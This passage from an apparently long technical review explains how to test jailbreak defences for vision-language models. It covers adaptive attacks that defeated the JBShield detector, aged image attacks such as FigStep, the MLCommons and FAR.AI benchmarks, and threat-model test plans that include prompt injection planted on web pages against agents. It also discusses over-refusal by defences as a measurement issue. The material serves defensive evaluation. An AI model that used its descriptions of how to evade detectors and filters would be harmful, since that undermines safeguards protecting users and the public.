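Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If each judge calls 10% of answers harmful at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers, but κ will be zero. In the study, κ was mostly near zero or negative, so a defence that scores well with one judge may score badly with the other.

Some collections of image attacks also contain requests that can be recognised as harmful from the text alone. Guo and colleagues passed only the typed part of each request to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that cannot accept pictures. It failed to refuse 0.7% of the requests in VLSafe, which pairs harmful text with ordinary photographs, so success on VLSafe is evidence that a defence can recognise harmful text. On MM-SafetyBench's combined pictures, where the harm is partly in the image, the same model failed to refuse 80%.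 Adding written captions reduced this to 47%.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Every cross-test above, except the last E2AT test, used attacks prepared without regard to the defence. An attacker who knows about the defence can do much better. Nasr and colleagues broke most of 12 text defences that had reported attack success rates near zero. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes how one such defence was broken and rebuilt on the text model Llama-3-8B.

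JBShield monitors two signals inside the model, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. The JBShield paper reported an attack success rate of 0% even for an attack designed to weaken the first signal and strengthen the second. Derya and Sunar built a stronger attack that targeted only the harmful-content signal, pushing it below its threshold. It succeeded on up to 53.4% of requests. When they recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples, the attack's success rate was still 44% to 64%.

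The weakness comes from requiring both signals to be high, since an attacker then has to defeat only one of them. This weakness is not specific to text. If DefenSee follows the rule in its appendix, it has the same structure, and an attacker would only need to keep the input's similarity to known malicious examples below 0.72. Nobody has published a test of this.

Derya and Sunar's replacement defence, RTV, takes 15 measurements of how strongly the model's internal state points towards refusal, at three layers and five positions in the prompt. It compares these measurements with typical values for harmless prompts and for plainly harmful ones. For each group, the distance is

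d = √[ (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) ]

where f is the list of 15 measurements, μ is the group's average, and Σ describes how the measurements vary together. RTV flags a prompt that is far from both groups. A plainly harmful prompt can pass, because the model is expected to refuse it without help.

This defence caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had broken JBShield, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary and plainly harmful prompts. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 81% of them. Derya and Sunar then attacked their own defence with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many search steps. Most searches ran close to their limit of 600 steps, but the successful ones took 181 on average, which suggests a longer search of the same kind would gain little.

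RTV resisted this attacker but was weaker than JBShield against some other attacks. It detected only 58% of prompts from PAIR, an attack that writes natural-sounding requests, compared with 77% for JBShield. On AutoDAN, another automated attack, RTV detected 72% and JBShield 97%. JBShield has an advantage in this comparison because it uses examples of each attack for calibration, while RTV uses none. Still, an adaptive test covers one line of attack in depth, and a defence can pass it while missing simpler attacks of another kind.

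The lesson about testing carries over to VLMs better than the numbers do. Pixels are easier to optimise than words, so an attacker with access to a VLM's parameters might evade a detector like RTV with less effort than a text attacker. The signal that the detector relies on may also differ between text and images. Li, Zhang and colleagues found a small group of neurons behind refusals of harmful text but no comparable group for harmful images, so a detector calibrated on written prompts might not detect a harmful image at all.

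### Test sets that have aged

A defence can also score well because the attack no longer works on the model. FigStep had an average ASR of 82.5% on open models from 2023. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, it succeeded on 4.2% of requests to each of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025. The studies used different judges and different kinds of model, but the difference in judges alone can't explain so large a decline on leading closed models.

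With so few successes to prevent, FigStep can hardly distinguish a good defence from a bad one on GPT-5. If testers sent 50 of its pictures, a defence that did nothing would have about a 12% chance of a perfect score:

(1 − 0.042)^50 ≈ 0.12

Old attack images are still useful for checking that a known weakness has not returned, and they still work on some models. The FigStep attack succeeded on 24% of requests to ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Flash and 51% of those to GLM-4.1V, an open model.

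Drawn text is still dangerous. Song and colleagues' degraded text, combined with a role-play template, succeeded on 43% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer than the Claude model that mostly resisted FigStep. Other ways of splitting or disguising a request have also remained more effective than FigStep. For example, MML succeeded on 15% of requests to GPT-5 and 51% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack that has become less effective uses a particular set of pictures with a particular message, and developers may well have trained their models on those pictures or similar ones.

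Guo and colleagues expect the pattern to repeat, with defences solving each new collection of attacks before another appears. If they are right, a near-zero rate on a public collection may be informative at first but will usually be out of date within a few years.

### The case for a narrow defence

A defence against only one class of attack can still be useful if its designers state its limits. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) restricts its claim to typographic attacks. Its experiments cover only misleading words in an image that cause a wrong answer, such as a false label on an object, and not harmful requests drawn as text.

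QuISE finds the words in the picture that might influence the answer and makes two edited copies, replacing those words with different irrelevant ones in each. If the model gives the same valid answer to both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer to the original picture. On four VLMs, this corrected between 68% and 75% of the errors the attacks caused, and spoiled about 1% or less of the answers that were already right. The main drawback is weaker performance on questions that require reading text in the picture, where Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its performance.

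The same procedure would probably fail against a jailbreak. QuISE does not accept a refusal as a valid answer. If the model refused both edited pictures, or gave two different replies because the edits had removed the request, QuISE would return the answer to the original picture, which is the harmful one. Returning the original answer is a sensible precaution against a misleading label, but a jailbreak defence needs to refuse when in doubt.

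Supporters of narrow defences can reply that no operator has to rely on one alone. If a request must pass two independent checks, each of which can block it, the combined ASR for a fixed attack cannot exceed the lower of the two:

ASR with both ≤ min(ASR with the first, ASR with the second)

On GPT-4o, the highest success rate among the four attacks was 56.1% against JailGuard and 18.7% against QGuard. Used together, the two defences should keep the rate for each attack to at most about 3.1%, because each is strong where the other is weak. Combining defences that are weak against the same attack would help much less. CIDER and JailGuard both do well against CS-DJ and badly against MML, so an operator who used both would still be vulnerable to MML.

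Combining checks can also increase refusals of harmless requests. If one check wrongly blocks 12% of ordinary requests and another blocks 5%, together they block between 12% and 17%. JailGuard's effect on MM-Vet scores suggests that some combinations would stop most attacks but make the model nearly useless.

The limit on the combined ASR also applies only to attacks that stay the same. An attacker who knows about both checks can look for an input that passes both. This is harder if changing an input to pass one check makes it more likely to fail the other, as with RTV's measurements, where suppressing refusal made a prompt look abnormal. If the two checks respond to unrelated features of the image, an attacker may be able to get past them one at a time.

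## Turning a threat model into a test plan for a defence

A defence can stop one attack and miss another, so its developer needs a test plan before testing starts. In the plan, the developer lists the attackers who could reach the system, decides which of them the defence should stop, and chooses test attacks to represent them. Two public projects, by MLCommons and FAR.AI, are examples of this process, although both deal mainly with text.

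### A benchmark with a stated scope

MLCommons is an industry consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who sends one text prompt through the ordinary interface and cannot see the model's parameters or system prompt. Its stated exclusions include image inputs, multi-turn conversations, tool-using agents and attacks on the training data. In the notation used earlier, the attacker is (none, unaware, one attempt, template or search, untested).

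They sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model received the plain requests and versions rewritten with jailbreak techniques, eleven of which count towards the results. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons calls the difference the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe answers without an attack − safe answers under attack = 88.92% − 81.35% = 7.57 percentage points

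The average combines very different results across models and attacks. The gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. Those three may have detected the jailbreaks or failed to interpret the rewritten requests. Attacks that used role-play or templates got unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for attacks that encoded or slightly reworded the request. The overall 18.65% understates the risk from an attacker who chooses role-play or templates.

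The automatic judge adds more uncertainty. On a set of human-labelled answers, it flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any model's answers as unsafe, about twice the rate reported under attack, so the labelled answers must have been harder to judge than the benchmark's answers as a whole. If the judge makes more mistakes on answers to jailbreaks than on answers to plain requests, its errors may account for some of the 7.57 points.

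The benchmark is more useful as an example of how to state a scope. Maple and colleagues argue that benchmarks meant for purchasing, release decisions or regulation "must state why each attack and hazard is in or out". They leave out specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, because an attacker would gain little from a jailbreak there. Their safety standard requires only a disclaimer for such advice, and someone who uses a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers. They leave out images for a practical reason, which is that image attacks need different assumptions about access and different test procedures.

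### Images in the earlier versions

An earlier version, described in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), did test images. It tested five VLMs on 400 prompts, each pairing a picture with a short sentence. The picture and sentence are dangerous only together, as with a picture of a bleach container and the question "Should I drink this?". Two attack techniques reduced safe answers from 83.25% to 57.98%. On 39 text systems, a larger set of techniques reduced them from 79.89% to 60.07%, but the two drops are not directly comparable because the requests and judging instructions differed.

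The image result depends heavily on one of the two techniques. The weaker technique reduced safe answers by between 3% and 20% on each model. The stronger one worked every time on one model and never on another. If the two count equally, the stronger technique must have reduced safe answers by at least 30 points on average to produce the overall drop of 25. A test with only the weaker technique would have made the same models look much safer. Goel and colleagues do not name the techniques, so readers cannot tell whether the techniques changed the pictures, the words or both.

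Version 0.7 contains no test results. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies text jailbreaks by how they manipulate the prompt, and requires each attack to fit exactly one category. It also sorts attacks into Tier 1, which counts towards published results, and Tiers 2 and 3, which are for wider research. The tiers describe an attack's role in the benchmark, not the attacker's strength.

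In the classification, the "prevalence" of each kind of attack is its share of the evidence used to build the classification. It does not measure how often attackers use the technique, which is what prevalence means elsewhere in this field. A technique that researchers often write about could therefore look common even if few attackers use it.

MLCommons (2026) lists tests that combine text and images as one of its next priorities. Until it adds them, a company that cites a version 1.0 score for a VLM should say that the score covers only typed prompts.

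### A minimum standard for hosted models

The minimum standard in *AI Security Leaderboard* is deliberately low. It requires hosted models to resist readily available attacks in five dangerous fields, using defences that other companies have already deployed. A model that fails lacks protection that its developer could have added. Because the standard covers only these attacks, a model may pass and still be vulnerable to others.

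The standard covers 67 techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Like the leaderboard's tests, it leaves out attacks that adapt by repeatedly querying the target.

MLCommons also summarises results differently from FAR.AI, averaging over attacks rather than counting universal jailbreaks. If one attack works on 80% of requests in a field and nine others always fail, the first still passes FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak, but the average success rate over all ten is 8%.

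A fixed threshold is sensitive to errors by the judge, however. FAR.AI's automatic judge missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures. If those rates applied to every attack, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score only

0.90 × 0.764 + 0.10 × 0.023 ≈ 69%

and would not count as universal. The leaderboard may therefore miss some jailbreaks that an attacker would find very useful.

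### What experienced attackers use

The best public evidence on attackers outside universities comes from *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, who attack systems to find weaknesses. The jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to report them, from the UK and US governments' AI safety institutes, and from academic papers.

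Nineteen of the 28 disguise the request and the answer with a cipher. The others use techniques such as role-play, prompt injection and text strings added to the request. None of the techniques they describe uses an image.

This is weak evidence that attackers avoid images. Red-teamers developed many of these jailbreaks against safeguards for biological weapons, and Zhu and colleagues chose the 28 to cover a range of techniques, not to measure how common each one is. The collection shows that a test plan for a VLM needs typed attacks, including encoded ones, as well as image attacks.

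It also weakens the argument that testers can leave out complicated attacks because these make the model's answers too poor to be dangerous. On scientific questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance when jailbroken, but the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort.

FAR.AI's standard leaves out the group of attacks that includes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the strongest jailbreak in the study. This attack repeatedly queries a service to find text that gets past its filters. On three Claude models, it evaded Anthropic's filter on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, with less than a 5% loss in performance. The sample is small, but the result shows that testing a defence only on fixed attacks can miss serious weaknesses.

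### From deployment to claim

A developer can turn a threat model into a test plan in seven steps:

1. Describe the deployment and the harm. The description should cover the filters, the usage limits and who can supply pictures. The harm needs a rule that a judge can apply, such as "the answer gives actionable help with making explosives".
2. List the attackers who could reach the system, with their access, knowledge of the defence, attempts, automation and the observers they must evade. Attackers who are expensive to simulate belong on the list too.
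3. Mark each tier as in scope, out of scope or untested, and give a reason.
4. Choose test attacks for every tier in scope, including attacks that adapt to the defence if the attacker could learn about it.
5. Fix the number of attempts and the spending limit before seeing any results.
6. Add harmless images and requests to measure wrongful refusals.
7. Write a claim that gives the results and names the tiers left out.

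The third step requires distinguishing tiers that are out of scope from tiers that are untested, which benchmarks do not need to do. A tier is out of scope if a fact about the deployment rules the attacker out, if another safeguard is responsible for stopping them, or if the developer does not claim to stop them. It is untested if the attacker might succeed and nobody has checked. Version 0.7 of the MLCommons benchmark leaves out multi-turn conversations partly because they are hard to label consistently. That is a sensible reason for a benchmark to omit them, but attackers can still use them, so a developer who relies on the benchmark should mark multi-turn attacks as untested. The same applies to the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI leaves out because of their cost.

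For the fourth step, *MMJailBench* (2026) offers a useful design. It separately varies whether the instruction is typed or written in the picture, how the prompt frames the request, and what the picture shows. Models differed in which picture conditions made them vulnerable, so a set of attacks that exposes one model's weaknesses may miss another's. The set also needs to include typed jailbreaks. In *JailBreakV* (2024), one kind of typed jailbreak succeeded on 62–65% of requests to a 2023 LLaVA model, whether the accompanying picture was natural, generated, blank or noise.

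Testers should tune their attacks on requests and models they will not use in the final test. For version 1.0, MLCommons tuned on about 15 separate requests and three models, and kept the settings that worked best. By mistake, one of those models was also among the eight in the final test, so its result may look worse than it should.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists mixing single-attempt and many-attempt attacks as a common fault, along with ignoring the trade-off between safety and excessive refusal. Testers can avoid the first fault by fixing the number of attempts in advance. To avoid the second, they need to run both harmful and harmless requests with the defence on and off. The invented figures below show how this can reveal a problem.

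| Requests | Result counted | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no attack | Unsafe answers | 5% | 4% |
| Harmful, drawn as text in a picture | Unsafe answers | 40% | 10% |
| Harmless, with an ordinary photograph | Refusals | 1% | 2% |
| Harmless, drawn as text in a picture | Refusals | 2% | 30% |

The defence appears excellent in the first three rows, but the last suggests that it has mostly learned to refuse pictures of text, including a photographed note that asks for the capital of Peru. Maple and colleagues note that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". MLCommons considers similar over-refusal a real possibility for text models, because developers may train them to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak.

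The harmless set should therefore include pictures that resemble the attacks, as well as receipts, medical scans and documents in several languages. It also has to be reasonably large. If a model refuses 10 of 500 harmless requests, the measured refusal rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 1.1% and 3.6%.

### A hosted chat service with image upload

Suppose a company runs a chat service, keeps its model's parameters secret, and allows each account 200 messages with images per day. It wants to stop people from getting actionable help with explosives. Its filters check each uploaded image and each finished answer.

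| Attacker | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sends ready-made pictures or typed jailbreaks once | In scope | Anyone with an account can do this |
| Randomly varies a picture, up to 200 attempts | In scope | The daily limit allows it |
| Uses an AI attacker that adapts over several messages | In scope | People can run such software without special skill |
| Builds images on open models, then sends them | In scope | The attacker needs no access to the company's parameters |
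| Spreads attempts over many accounts | Untested | The test uses one account and does not measure how well the company links accounts |
| Has the model's parameters | Out of scope | The company keeps them secret, but a leak would end this exclusion |
| Plants instructions in a picture that an innocent user uploads | Out of scope | A separate test covers attacks on users |

If the service uses a public image encoder, the company should add a tier for images built on that encoder.

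Testing 300 requests with 200 attempts each would take 60,000 messages per attack. To save money, the company could make one attempt at each of the 300 requests and 200 attempts at each of a random 50, then report the two results separately. Averaging them would hide how much repeated attempts help the attacker.

The claim might then read as follows, with invented results:

> With both filters on, an attacker with one account got actionable help with explosives on 4 of 50 requests, with up to 200 attempts per request. The service refused 10 of 500 harmless requests with images. We tested ready-made, randomly varied and adaptive attacks, and images built using open models. We did not test attackers with several accounts. The claim does not cover attackers who have the model's parameters, or instructions planted in other people's pictures.

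This is less impressive than "blocks 92% of jailbreaks", but a customer can tell from it whether the test matches their own concerns.

### A VLM released with open weights

If the same company publishes the model's parameters, most of these answers change. Users can run their own copies, so the company can no longer limit attempts or close accounts. Users can also delete any filter supplied with the model, so the test should use the model without filters, even if the company recommends them.

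| Attacker | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sends ready-made pictures or typed jailbreaks to an unmodified copy | In scope | Many people will use the model through simple apps |
| Optimises images with the model's own gradients | In scope | Everyone who downloads the model has the gradients |
| Runs an adaptive AI attacker without a limit on attempts | In scope | Nobody can count or stop the attempts |
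| Retrains the model until it stops refusing | Out of scope | The company does not claim that its defence can prevent this |
| Uses the model to build images against other companies' products | Untested | The result depends on products that the company may not know about |

A single success rate would be misleading for the second and third tiers, because attackers choose how many optimisation steps or attempts to use. The company should show how the rate rises with that number, and how much computation its largest test used.

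Because retraining is out of scope, the company can say that its safety training makes casual misuse harder, but it cannot use this defence to argue that a dangerous ability is safe to release. When deciding whether to release it, the company has to assume that some users will remove the refusals. It also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so an attack invented next year will still work on them.

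The MLCommons results cover only part of the first tier. All eight models in version 1.0 have open weights, but the testers used them through a hosting company and sent one text prompt at a time. The results are therefore informative about someone who uses an app built on one of these models, but have almost no bearing on someone who downloads the weights. FAR.AI's standard does not cover that second case because it applies only to hosted models.

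### An agent that reads web pages

For an agent that shops or fills in forms for a user, the most important attacker is usually someone who controls part of a web page. The harm is an action the agent takes, such as a payment to the wrong person, possibly without ever writing a forbidden answer. The plan below is for an agent that works from screenshots without human supervision.

| Attacker | Status | Reason |
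|---|---|---|
| Plants fixed text in a comment, review or advertisement | In scope | Many websites let strangers post content |
| Practises on their own copy of the agent, then plants the best version | In scope | Anyone can open an account and test pages privately |
| Optimises a patch of pixels for an advertisement | Untested | The testers have no attack that still works when the patch moves on the page |
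| Makes changes too small for a person to notice | Out of scope | Nobody watches the screen, so the attacker can use visible changes |
| Asks their own agent for forbidden information | Out of scope | The chat service's jailbreak test covers this |

If the user watched the agent work, the fourth row would be in scope, and the test would need to measure whether people notice the attack.

An attacker who plants content on a page may get only one attempt per user but reach thousands of users. If the planted message works on 1% of visits and 5,000 agents each visit the page once, about 50 will do what the attacker wants. Limiting attempts per account does not reduce this number.

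Maple and colleagues point to WASP, a test of web agents that separately measures how often an attack diverts the agent from its task and how often the attacker achieves their final goal. The company should report both, because a diverted agent has followed the wrong person's instructions even if it fails to complete the payment, and a more capable agent might complete it.

The harmless part of the test needs ordinary pages that contain instructions, such as "enter your postcode to see delivery times". An agent that ignored everything written on a page would resist all planted text but could not fill in a form. The test should therefore compare how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with the defence on and off.

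For this agent, the company could report how often planted text caused a payment, how many times the attacker practised beforehand, and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed. It should also state that it has not tested optimised patches, and it should make no claim about jailbreaks in general.

### Whether naming a gap helps attackers

A company may reasonably worry that publishing this kind of table will help attackers choose their targets, though some details carry more risk than others. Publishing a prompt that works on 60% of requests gives attackers a method they can use, while writing "We did not test several accounts" reveals only that evidence is missing.

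MLCommons publishes its scope, broad attack categories and pooled results, but withholds the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the full evidence. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication and offers it on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.

A company that hides the scope of its defence misleads customers more than it hinders attackers. An attacker can often find a gap by trying a few attacks, and the FAR.AI experiments suggest that this can take few resources on weakly defended models. A hospital or school choosing a VLM is much less likely to run such tests, so it may assume that "resistant to jailbreaks" covers image uploads when it does not.

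Some results should still stay private for a time. If testing reveals a working attack on a hosted service, the company can fix the weakness before publishing the details. It can't fix existing copies of an open-weight model, so withholding the details may be the only way to slow misuse. MLCommons decides what to publish based on the worst realistic harm, because nobody can take back a published result. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects to keep publishing only results pooled across all models.

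Withholding attacks also makes it harder for developers to train a model on the exact test, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the attacks were strong. A company that keeps its attacks secret should let an independent reviewer examine them and publicly name the reviewer. Otherwise, an attack type could be labelled "in scope" when the defence had been tested only on a few old images that no longer worked on the model even without the defence.
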